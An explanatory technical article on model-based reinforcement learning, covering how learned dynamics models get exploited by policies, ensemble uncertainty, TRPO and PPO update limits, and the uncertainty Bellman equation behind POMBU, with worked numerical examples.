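# Uncertainty penalties on policy updates in model-based reinforcement learning, and how they relate to TRPO and PPO

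## Learning a policy inside a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by practising inside a learned model of its environment, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what will happen next. This requires little real data, but a known weakness is that the agent comes to depend on the network's mistakes and then does badly in the real environment. One remedy is to cap how far a single training step may change the agent's behaviour, as the widely used algorithms Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) do. Another is to add an uncertainty penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes changes in behaviour more heavily where the network's predictions are uncertain.

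### States, rewards and values

Half Cheetah, a flat two-legged robot in a physics simulator, is a standard test in this field. Its task is to run forwards, and at each small time step it is in some **state**. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera et al., 2018) describes that state by the robot's joint angles, its joint velocities and the position of the centre of mass of one part of its body. The **action** is the set of torques that the motors apply. After each action the robot receives a **reward**, a single number. In this paper it is the forward velocity minus 0.05 times the squared size of the action, which rewards speed and penalises large torques. The **return** is the sum of the rewards over a run, which here lasts 100 steps. For longer tasks, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. With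 γ at 0.99, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps, and rewards beyond the next hundred steps or so count for little.

A **policy** is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. In the methods covered here, it is a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each possible action. Learning means adjusting the network's weights to increase the average return.

To know which way to adjust them, an algorithm needs to judge single actions, and the reward of the moment is a poor guide: a hard push may earn speed now and a fall ten steps later. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the standard definitions. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows its policy after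 that. The **advantage** is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the cheetah's V in mid-stride is 150 and a slightly harder push with the hind leg has a Q of 156. The harder push has an advantage of +6, so training should make it more probable. An action with a Q of 141 has an advantage of −9 and should become less probable. These updates depend on the estimates of Q, so errors in the estimates can move the policy in the wrong direction.

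### The training loop

Model-free algorithms estimate these quantities directly from real experience and need a great deal of it. Many of the most successful ones collect a batch of data, use it to improve the policy a little, and then discard it. In Kurutach and colleagues' comparisons, the PPO baseline trained for 10 million time steps. A simulator can supply that many, but a physical robot wears out, needs supervision and runs no faster than real time.

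The model-based alternative is a loop:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record every transition (state, action, reward, next state).
2. Fit the learned model to all the transitions recorded so far, so that it predicts the next state from the current state and action. Some versions have it predict the reward too; others assume that the reward formula is known.
3. Improve the policy on imagined rollouts. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy picks an action for that predicted state, and so on.
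4. When the policy stops improving inside the model, go back to step 1 with the new policy.

In 1991, Richard Sutton's Dyna already mixed real experience with experience generated by a learned model, which reduces the real experience needed. For the Half Cheetah task, Kurutach and colleagues collected 3,000 real time steps in each round of the loop, then gave the policy 50,000 imagined steps for every update. They kept the real transitions in the data set from round to round, and the imagined ones required only computation. Even so, a Half Cheetah run took about 29 hours on one graphics processor, most of it spent fitting the models.

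In most of this research, the "real" environment is itself a physics simulator, and the learned model approximates that simulator, but some work uses physical robots. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot whose policy learned to race from data the robot collected itself. After 11 minutes of real driving, the policy clearly beat a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model.

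### Model exploitation

Training a policy inside a learned model tends to lead the policy to states and actions where the model's errors affect what it learns. The training would be safe if the model were accurate, or if it were wrong only where its errors had no effect on the policy.

Suppose the cheetah has a familiar gait with a true return of 100. Real data cover this gait well, and the model predicts 102. Suppose also that twenty untried gaits each have a true return of 40, and that the model's predictions for them range from −30 to 110 because it lacks data on them. Policy training moves towards the gait with the highest prediction, 110, and the real return drops from 100 to 40. Picking the maximum creates an optimistic bias even though the model's predictions for the untried gaits are right on average.

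*RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, describes model exploitation as what happens when a policy finds transitions that the model misestimates and so earns high returns that do not carry over to the true environment. Any optimiser that searches for high predicted return will do this, and Gammelli and colleagues point out that planning algorithms do it too.

The usual remedies for overfitting, such as checking the model on held-out data, don't solve the problem. Held-out data tests the model's accuracy only on states like those already recorded. Kurutach and colleagues stress that policy training then steers the policy towards states where data are scarce, which this check doesn't cover.

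Errors also compound. If the model's first prediction puts the cheetah's torso one degree too far forward, the second prediction starts from that wrong state and adds its own error. After twenty steps, the imagined robot may be in a posture that no real run has produced. Each step can add an error that affects the rewards at all the remaining steps, so the worst-case error in the predicted return grows with roughly the square of the horizon.

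Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put this into a bound. The real return of a policy is at least its predicted return minus a gap C, where

C = 2γ · r_max · (m + 2d) / (1 − γ)² + 4 · r_max · d / (1 − γ)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, m is the model's error on states that the data-collecting policy visits, and d is the distance between the new policy and the data-collecting one. The first term contains the square of the horizon. If the policy's predicted return rises by more than C, its real return must rise too. The bound is very pessimistic because it doesn't account for the model's ability to generalise beyond its data. To see what happens in practice, the same group trained a model on one policy's data, then kept changing the policy without refitting the model and measured the error. The error grew as the policy moved away, but more slowly when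 the model had seen more data.

Strictly speaking, even a very good model almost never rules out exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when their true order is the reverse. The paper proves that such a pair exists in any set of policies that contains some policy and all small variations of it, unless the model ranks the policies exactly correctly or rates them all equally. This holds even if the set is restricted to nearly optimal policies. The theorem does not show that training will find such a pair or that the resulting loss would be large. The proof also covers only finite sets of states and actions, whereas the cheetah's are continuous.

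A second result in the same paper is more useful in practice. It gives a safe horizon within which the model's comparison of two policies is never wrong by more than a chosen tolerance, and that horizon shrinks as the model error grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the simplest version allows the comparison to be wrong by up to 100 times the model error when γ is 0.9, and up to 10,000 times when γ is 0.99. No return can exceed 100 in the second case, so this version is useless once the model's transition probabilities are off by more than 1%.

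The harm from model errors depends on the task and the horizon. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a method that replans its actions at every step. In a check on one simulated task, swinging a two-link pendulum upright, the method's predicted and actual returns differed little. The paper attributes this to the method's short planning horizon and adds that replanning may compensate for some errors. Long imagined rollouts are harder because they become less realistic the further they get from states the agent has actually seen, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

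### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A single network's prediction for a posture absent from its training data looks like its prediction for an ordinary stride, so the output doesn't show that the first is a guess. An **ensemble** is an easy way to detect such guesses. The designer trains several networks on the same task, with different initial weights or different resamplings of the data. Where data are plentiful, the networks all have to fit the same transitions, so they end up agreeing. Where data are scarce, they can disagree, and one network may predict a stumble where another predicts a leap.

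Their disagreement measures **epistemic uncertainty**, which comes from limited data and would shrink with more. **Aleatoric uncertainty** is randomness in the environment itself, which no amount of data removes. If the cheetah's track had patches of ice at random spots, a model trained on a million strides might estimate very precisely that one stride in ten slips, but it still could not predict whether the next one will.

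Frauenknecht and colleagues describe the common ensemble design that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Each network predicts a bell curve over next states, with a mean and a spread. The spread represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the networks' predictions represent epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles whose networks each predict a single next state capture only epistemic uncertainty.

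Exploitation depends on the epistemic part of the uncertainty. A policy that runs over well-studied ice faces risk, but the model has no large error there for the policy to exploit. Measuring the error itself requires the real environment, so disagreement among the networks is only a proxy for it. The proxy works only if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true dynamics. If they are all too simple in the same way, they can make the same wrong prediction.

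### ME-TRPO

Kurutach and colleagues were among the first in deep reinforcement learning to use an ensemble to discourage policies from exploiting errors in a learned model. Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, runs TRPO on imagined rollouts. At every imagined step it picks one of the networks at random to predict the next state, so that the policy cannot exploit the errors of any single network for long. The ensemble also determines when to stop. After every five updates, ME-TRPO estimates the policy's return under each network separately, and training continues as long as more than 70% of the networks show an improvement. If the policy keeps failing this test for 25 updates, the algorithm collects more data from the real environment.

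On six simulated robot tasks, ME-TRPO matched strong model-free algorithms with about a hundredth of the real data. The runs lasted only 100 or 200 steps, and Janner and colleagues later noted that methods that start their rollouts from the beginning of the task resort to shortened benchmarks because errors compound. Performance improved as the ensemble grew from one network to five, ten and twenty, most of all on harder tasks such as Half Cheetah. Averaging the networks' predictions at each step worked less well than using one chosen at random, and it did not prevent overfitting on Half Cheetah, probably because averaging discards the disagreement between networks.

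The most informative test replaced the ensemble with a single network. When TRPO trained a policy for a swimming robot this way, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell, even though TRPO capped every update. One likely reason is that the cap limits only how far each update moves the policy from the one just before it. A round contains at least 25 updates, which together can move the policy far from the one that collected the data.

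The bound from Janner and colleagues includes a distance d, which a cap on policy updates limits (at least one update at a time), and a model error m, which is a single number for the whole environment. A real learned model is accurate in some states and very inaccurate in others, but a cap that ignores the model allows the policy to move equally far in both. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2019) keeps PPO's limit and adds a penalty on policy changes where the ensemble's estimate of Q is uncertain. It remains unclear how much this penalty adds once the limit is in place.

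## How TRPO and PPO limit the size of a policy update

In each round of training, TRPO and PPO compute a new policy from a batch of data that the old policy collected. The batch contains only states that the old policy reached, so it becomes less informative as the new policy moves away from the old one. Both algorithms therefore limit the size of each update, whether the data is real or, as in ME-TRPO, imagined.

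### The surrogate objective

Write J(π) for the average discounted return of a policy π. An identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact difference between an old policy π and a new policy π′:

J(π′) − J(π) = average, over runs of π′, of the sum of γ^t · A(s_t, a_t)

Here A is the advantage relative to the old policy. Whenever the new policy picks an action that is better than the old policy's average, the return rises by that action's discounted advantage. However, evaluating the identity requires trajectories from the new policy, which the algorithm has not yet found.

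The **surrogate objective** uses the old policy's runs instead:

L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · average of ρ · A(s, a)

The average covers the states and actions in the old policy's data, with later steps discounted. The **probability ratio** ρ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, so an action that the new policy takes twice as often counts double. This corrects for the change in actions, but not for the change in the states the policy visits.

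For example, suppose a robot takes only two strides and pushes hard in each with probability p. A hard push earns 1 point and a normal stride earns nothing, but a second hard push also makes the robot stumble and lose 5 points. Without discounting, the true return is 2p − 5p². The old policy has p = 0.1.

| Probability of a hard push | Surrogate objective | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (old policy) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
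| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 | −3.00 |

The surrogate and the true return have the same value and slope at the old policy. The gap between them is 5(p − 0.1)², so doubling the step quadruples the error. The error comes from the state just after a hard push, where a second hard push reduces the return. The old policy enters that state in one run out of ten, and the surrogate keeps this 10% weight even for a new policy that enters it half the time.

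*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO, uses the fact that the surrogate matches the true return in value and slope at the current policy, provided the policy's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the true return. The match does not determine how small the step has to be.

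### A lower bound on the improvement

Kakade and Langford answered that question for one kind of update. Their new policy follows the old one most of the time and, with a small probability f at each step, takes its action from a candidate policy instead. They proved that

J(new) − J(old) ≥ f/(1 − γ) · [G − 2fγM / (1 − γ(1 − f))]

where G is the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and M is the candidate's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. For small f the gain grows in proportion to f and the penalty in proportion to f², so some small f always helps if G is positive. The safe f is tiny, however. Take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and a G of 0.1 on a scale where returns also run from 0 to 1. Kakade and Langford's formula then sets f to 0.00025, so the new policy listens to the candidate in one decision out of 4,000,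 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any two policies that choose actions at random, with a measure of the distance between them in place of f:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − c · (largest KL divergence in any state), where c = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

The **KL divergence** in a state is the average, over the old policy's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one. It is zero if the two policies are identical there, and for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change. If a policy picks between two actions with equal probability, a shift to 57% and 43% gives a divergence of about 0.01. If a policy draws one motor's torque from a bell curve, moving the curve's centre by 14% of its standard deviation gives about the same value.

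The factors in c come from the proof, in which both policies use the same random numbers so that they usually pick the same action. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, and the surrogate accounts for the first disagreement correctly. Its error comes only from runs with two or more disagreements, which is why the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the policies. A_max, the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, measures how much one decision can matter. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a longer task leaves more time for a first disagreement and more steps afterwards for a second one to do harm. At γ = 0 the penalty is zero, because only the first step counts and both policies start from the same states.

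An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side in every round never makes the policy worse, as long as it knows the advantages exactly. The right-hand side equals J(π) for the old policy, so its maximum is at least J(π), and the new policy's true return is at least that maximum. In practice the penalty is far too large. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, c is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 in one state lowers the guaranteed return by 396.

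Computing the largest divergence over all states is also impractical. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that uses the average over the old policy's states:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · (average of ρ · A) − 2γM′/(1 − γ)² · √(½ · average KL)

M′ is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, again ignoring the sign. The square root alone would make the penalty harsher for small steps, but M′ also shrinks to zero as the new policy approaches the old one. From this bound, Achiam and colleagues derived that one update with an average KL divergence of at most δ can cause a loss of at most √(2δ) · γM′/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01, M′ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 1.3 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 140, which exceeds the highest possible return of 100, so the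 bound gives no useful guarantee.

TRPO puts the old policy first in the KL divergence, while Achiam and colleagues put the new one first, which changes the value slightly. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the improvement guarantee holds in either order, because the inequality behind it bounds the same distance in both cases.

### TRPO's trust region

TRPO keeps the form of the bound but drops its constant. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller penalty weight that worked reliably, so they replaced the penalty with a hard limit, called a trust region. TRPO maximises the surrogate objective subject to an average KL divergence of at most δ. They set δ to 0.01 in all their experiments. Later users have often tuned δ, and one comparison of robot tasks used values between 0.04 and 0.13.

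Each update takes five steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the surrogate objective with respect to the policy's weights.
2. Approximate the KL divergence near the old policy by ½ · xᵀFx, where x is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities.
3. Solve Fs = g for the direction s. This is the natural gradient, which moves sensitive weights less than insensitive ones.
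4. Scale the step to √(2δ / sᵀFs) times s, the longest step that the approximation allows.
5. Check the real surrogate objective and the real KL divergence. If the first has not improved or the second exceeds δ, shorten the step and check again.

Suppose a policy has two weights with equal gradients of 1, and the first has 100 times as much effect on the KL divergence as the second. Ordinary gradient ascent would move both equally. A natural gradient step with a KL limit of δ = 0.01 moves the first by 0.0014 and the second by 0.14, for a total divergence of 0.01.

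F would have over a billion entries for the 33,500-weight network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games. TRPO avoids building it by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with single vectors. Ten iterations were enough, and the products could be computed from a tenth of the data. Without the line search in step 5, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

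In simulated locomotion tasks, TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. A version with a fixed penalty weight in place of the limit learned to balance a pole on a cart and to swim, but never learned to hop or walk forwards. The experiments compared limits on the largest and the average divergence only on the small pole-balancing task. TRPO learned somewhat more slowly with a limit on the largest divergence, but the results were similar.

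Schulman and colleagues mention that Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel limited the KL divergence in 2014 to discourage a policy from leaving the region where their estimated model of the dynamics was valid. TRPO has no model of the dynamics and limits the KL divergence to guard against error in its surrogate objective.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO is fairly complicated, and it does not work with network designs that use random noise such as dropout, or that share weights between the policy and the value estimate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar stability from ordinary gradient ascent. Their algorithm, PPO, makes several passes over the same batch, and it builds the limit into the objective:

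L_clip = average of min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. The usual value of ε is 0.2. The following table uses ε = 0.15, which keeps the clipped ratio between 0.85 and 1.15, and shows one sampled action, first with an advantage of +1 and then with −1.

| Ratio ρ | Objective, A = +1 | Effect on ρ | Objective, A = −1 | Effect on ρ |
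|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | raises it | −0.85 | none |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | raises it | −1.00 | lowers it |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | raises it | −1.10 | lowers it |
| 1.40 | 1.15 | none | −1.40 | lowers it |

With an advantage of +1, training makes the action more likely until the ratio reaches 1.15. Past that point the objective stays at 1.15, and the sample contributes no gradient. With an advantage of −1, training makes the action less likely until the ratio falls to 0.85.

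The minimum in the formula matters when a sample's ratio has moved in the wrong direction. If the ratio of the bad action has risen to 1.40, perhaps because of an update aimed at other samples, the clipped term is −1.15 and the unclipped term is −1.40. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the ratio. With clipping alone, this sample's gradient would be zero and would not correct the ratio.

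The PPO paper also tried a KL penalty whose weight doubles after an update that moves the policy too far and halves after one that moves it too little. Schulman and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, against 0.76 for ε = 0.1 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. The best adaptive penalty scored 0.74 and the best fixed one 0.72. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because the Half Cheetah policy ended up much worse than random. Each score averages 21 runs and has no error bars, so the small differences among the limited versions are weak evidence, but the gap between those versions and the unlimited one is large.

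### What clipping leaves open

Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the band, but it does not keep the ratio inside. If the good action's ratio is 1.14, the gradient is as strong as at 1.00, and a large step can carry the ratio to 1.30. At 1.30 this sample's gradient is zero, so its own term does not bring the ratio back. Other samples can push the ratio further because they update the same network weights.

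Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) observed in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that clipping has no effect on the first step of each round. All ratios start at 1, where the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, so the size of that step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. When they trained a simulated humanoid, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε, but the average KL divergence stayed small, at least with well-tuned settings.

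They then asked how much of PPO's success comes from clipping. The standard PPO code contained nine details that its paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and starting the network from specially scaled weights. Engstrom and colleagues added these details to TRPO, removed them from PPO, and also ran PPO with the details but without clipping. The average rewards, from at least 80 trained agents per entry, were:

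| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO, with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO, without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping, with the details | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On all three tasks, the implementation details changed the reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did. PPO without clipping roughly matched standard PPO on two tasks and fell behind on Walker2d. Differences in tuning probably explain why unclipped PPO did much worse in the PPO paper, where it scored −0.39. That paper kept the learning rate and most other settings the same for all versions. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each version, and the learning rate they found for unclipped PPO was between about an eighth and a fifth of the clipped version's.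 The smaller steps probably provided much of the limit on policy updates that clipping otherwise would. A fair test of any new term in PPO's objective therefore has to hold the implementation details fixed and tune the versions with and without the term equally.

Later studies do not settle whether clipping is needed. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) reviews several of them. One trained over 250,000 agents to compare five policy objectives and recommended clipping, but it did not test a KL penalty alone. Another found that a KL penalty did at least as well as clipping outside the usual robot benchmarks.

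Colletti and Holzinger also prove that clipping has the same gradient as a KL-penalised objective in which each sample has its own penalty weight. The weight is zero inside the clipping band and beyond it in the unfavoured direction. Past the boundary in the favoured direction, it jumps to exactly the value that cancels the sample's advantage, so the sample no longer contributes to the gradient. On five robot tasks, the two forms produced indistinguishable learning curves. The equivalence does not mean that clipping pulls the policy back towards the old one, because this weight is negative for good actions, whereas an ordinary KL penalty has a positive weight.

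Much of the recent work on the shape of PPO's clipping comes from training language models, where each action is the choice of the next token. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) criticizes clipping because samples past the boundary lose their gradient entirely, and proposes a version that keeps a bounded part of it. *BandPO* (2026) criticizes the fixed width of the clipping range. A limit on the ratio allows a change in probability that is proportional to the old probability. With ε = 0.15, an action with a probability of 1% reaches the upper boundary at 1.15%, while one with a probability of 50% can rise to 57.5%. The second change is about a hundred times as large in KL divergence if all other actions are grouped together. For an action at 90%, the upper boundary would be 103.5%, so it never takes effect. Clipping therefore stops raising the probability of rare actions that turn out well after only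 a small increase, and sets no effective upper limit for very likely ones.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, found that their theory does not support narrowing the clipping band as a precaution. They bound how far PPO can end up from a policy that no small change would improve. They have to assume a separate KL limit, because clipping alone does not provide one. For a fixed KL limit, the part of the bound due to clipping grows as the band narrows, because a narrower band cuts out more samples and distorts the direction of the update. Halving the width from 0.2 to 0.1 makes that part about 3.4 times as large. This is an upper bound under strong assumptions, so the actual distortion need not grow at that rate.

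### Errors in the advantage estimates

TRPO and PPO both have to estimate the advantages. TRPO's original version adds up the rewards that follow each action. PPO usually combines the observed rewards with a learned estimate of the state value V, often called the critic. A setting controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. Relying on it more reduces random noise, but errors in V then shift the advantage estimates.

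These errors also interact with clipping, because the sign of the advantage determines which side of the band a sample must cross to lose its gradient. Su and colleagues measured this in a small eight-step chain environment. With 64 updates per batch, errors in V changed which samples clipping suppressed, and the resulting distortion was about five times as large with a slow-learning critic as with a fast one. With 16 updates, no sample reached the boundary and the effect disappeared.

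The improvement bounds of 2015 and 2017 do not account for these errors. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues write that their theory "ignores estimation error for the advantage function", which Kakade and Langford's earlier analysis had considered. In practice, TRPO and PPO both rely on the estimates being right on average, so that individual errors mostly cancel over a large batch.

With real data, random noise is often the main problem, and a larger batch reduces it, but a learned model also introduces errors that remain at any batch size. If the model overrates the state that a hard push leads to, every imagined rollout through that state has the same error, and more rollouts only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Relying less on the critic does not help much either, because the same model predicts the states and often the rewards.

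Suppose an action has a true advantage of −1 but the model estimates it at +1. With ε = 0.15, PPO's objective favors raising the action's probability until the ratio of new to old probability reaches 1.15, just as it would if the estimate were correct. The next update measures the ratio from the new policy, so the probability can rise by another 15%. If each update moves the ratio just to the boundary, ten updates multiply the probability by about four, for example from 5% to 20%. Reducing ε, or δ in TRPO, would slow this down, but unlike an uncertainty penalty on the update, it would slow updates based on accurate estimates just as much.

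## Estimating how uncertain a predicted value is

To slow only the updates that rely on uncertain estimates, an algorithm needs a measure of how far the estimated Q could be from the true one for each action in an imagined rollout. The usual measure is σ, the standard deviation of Q across plausible models. The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not give σ directly, because the networks predict joint angles and velocities one time step ahead, while Q is a sum of rewards over hundreds of steps. A two-degree difference between predictions of the cheetah's torso angle may have little effect on that sum in mid-stride but a large effect when the robot is about to fall.

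The direct way to get σ is to start many imagined rollouts from the same state and action in each network, average each network's returns, and take the standard deviation of those averages. This takes too much computation to be practical. On the Half Cheetah task, Zhou and colleagues use 200 imagined rollouts of 200 steps for each update, or 40,000 actions, so five networks would require 200,000 separate averages. Their algorithm, POMBU, instead computes σ from one-step disagreements between the networks, which it adds up along the rollout.

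### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The Bellman equation, a basic tool of reinforcement learning, expresses the value of an action through the value of what follows: Q(s, a) is the expected reward plus the average of Q(s′, a′) over the next state s′ and the next action a′. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed that the variance of Q across plausible models obeys a similar relation:

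variance of Q(s, a) ≤ local uncertainty at (s, a) + average variance of Q(s′, a′)

Replacing the inequality with an equality gives the uncertainty Bellman equation. Its solution, computed backwards from the last step, is an upper bound on the true variance.

The recursion adds variances because adding standard deviations would overstate the uncertainty. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first earns one uncertain reward with variance v. The second leads through a chain of H states, each with its own uncertain reward of variance v/H. The total variance is v in both cases. Adding standard deviations along the chain, as many earlier exploration methods did, gives √H times the correct standard deviation, or about 3.2 times for a chain of ten.

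O'Donoghue and colleagues used the estimate for exploration, so their agent favoured actions with uncertain values. It beat DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, on 51 of 57 games. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) applied the same equation to PPO, again for exploration. A cautious algorithm can reverse the sign of the estimate to penalise uncertain actions.

The weak part of the original equation is its local term:

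local uncertainty = variance of the reward + Q_max² · (sum over next states of variance of P / average of P)

Here P is the probability of reaching a given next state, and Q_max is the largest possible size of Q, for example the horizon times the largest reward. The formula treats disagreement about the next state as if the largest possible return depended on it, whatever the states' actual values. This makes the term useless with an ensemble of neural networks. Suppose each of K networks predicts a single next state and no two predictions agree exactly. The sum then equals K − 1 in every state. With five networks, a horizon of 200 and rewards of at most 1, the local variance is at least 160,000 everywhere, however far apart the predictions are.

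For Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced this term with an estimate of how rarely the agent had seen similar situations, multiplied by a tuned constant. Zhou and colleagues object that such count-based estimates ignore the learned model, so the estimated uncertainty falls as data accumulate even if the model is too simple to fit them.

### POMBU's tighter bound

Zhou and colleagues replace the worst case with the average value function V̄, the value of each state averaged over the plausible models:

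u(s, a) = variance across models of [reward + average of V̄(s′)]

U(s, a) = u(s, a) + average of U(s′, a′)

The second average is over next states drawn from the average model and next actions drawn from the policy. Drawing from the average model is the same as picking one network at random and drawing from it. Disagreement about the next state now matters only if it changes the predicted reward or leads to states of different value. If two networks predict different postures that are equally good for running, the difference adds nothing to u.

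The proof that U is never smaller than the true variance of Q assumes that the agent never visits the same state twice in a run, and that the model's rewards and transition probabilities in one state are independent of those in every other state. Under the second assumption, knowing a network's error in one state gives no information about its error in another.

1. Write Q(s, a) as the reward plus the average of V(s′). The reward and the next-state probabilities depend on the model at s, while V(s′) depends on the model at later states.
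2. By the law of total variance, the variance of Q is the sum of two parts. One comes from uncertainty about the model at s, after averaging over everything later. The other is the average variance that remains once the model at s is known.
3. The later states differ from s, so their values are independent of the model at s. Averaging over them turns V into V̄, and the first part is exactly u(s, a).
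4. The second part is the variance of a weighted average of next-state values. The variance of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the variances, which bounds this part by the average variance of V(s′). The same inequality, applied to the policy's average over actions, replaces V(s′) with Q(s′, a′).

The bound holds at the last step because no steps follow it, and if it holds at one step, it also holds at the step before. Zhou and colleagues also prove that U is never larger than O'Donoghue and colleagues' bound, under the additional assumption that rewards and transitions are independent of each other.

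The POMBU paper compares its bound with the older one on a small chain with two plausible models. In one model, every action ends the run without reward. In the other, one of two actions earns 1 point and moves the agent along the chain, and the other action ends the run. The policy picks each action half the time. For the rewarding action at the start of a ten-step chain, the formulas give a true variance of 0.51 if the two assumptions hold. POMBU's bound is 0.59. The older bound, which grows with the square of the horizon, is about 134, although Q never reaches 2 in this example.

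### The estimation algorithm

POMBU represents the plausible models by an ensemble whose networks each predict one next state and one reward, and gives every network equal weight. A separate value network approximates V̄. It learns from imagined rollouts to predict the sum of the remaining rewards. For each imagined rollout, the algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. Give the state and action to all K networks, and collect K predicted next states and rewards.
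2. For each network, add the predicted reward to the value network's estimate for the predicted next state.
3. Take the variance of these K sums, dividing by K. This is the local variance.
4. Add the accumulated variance from the following step.
5. The square root of the total is σ for this action.

This example uses three networks and a rollout of three steps. Each cell shows the predicted reward plus the value of the predicted next state. The task ends after the third step, so the cells for that step show only the predicted reward.

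| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Local variance | Accumulated variance | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0 | 1.1 + 2.2 = 3.3 | 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7 | 0.060 | 0.147 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 1.0 + 1.3 = 2.3 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.16 |

At step 2 the networks agree on the reward, so all the local variance comes from differences in the values of the states they predict. The first action has the largest σ because three uncertain steps follow from it. If the local variance is the same at every step, σ grows with the square root of the number of steps left.

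Each σ is computed from the single rollout that followed the action, so it is a noisy estimate of the bound. It also depends on the value network, which starts out wrong. Zhou and colleagues prove that the recursion still converges to the right bound as long as the local variances become correct with training. In their Half Cheetah experiment, calculating the uncertainties took only about 1.4 minutes of a 12-hour run, not counting value network training.

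For long tasks, the algorithm includes the discount factor γ. Step 2 multiplies the next state's value by γ, and step 4 multiplies the following variance by γ², because scaling a quantity by γ scales its variance by γ². Future variance is therefore discounted more heavily than future reward. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps for rewards and about 50 for variances. A constant local variance of 0.06 would give a σ of at most 1.7, compared with 3.5 over 200 steps without discounting.

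### What the bound does with randomness

Step 4 of the proof contains the only inequalities, and both concern averages over chance outcomes. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) works out how much these inequalities overstate the variance. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and every plausible model agrees on these transitions. The value of each state has variance 1 across models, and the two values are independent. Q averages the two values, so their errors partly cancel and its variance is 0.5. POMBU's recursion passes back the average of the two variances, which is 1.

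Luis and colleagues derived an uncertainty Bellman equation that gives the variance exactly under the same two assumptions. Its local term is POMBU's local term minus a correction. For each model, they compute the variance, across the chance outcomes, of the difference between that model's value function and the average one. The correction is the mean of these variances over the models. In the coin example, POMBU's local term is zero and the correction is 0.5, so the exact local term is −0.5. This negative term cancels variance that the recursion would otherwise count in full.

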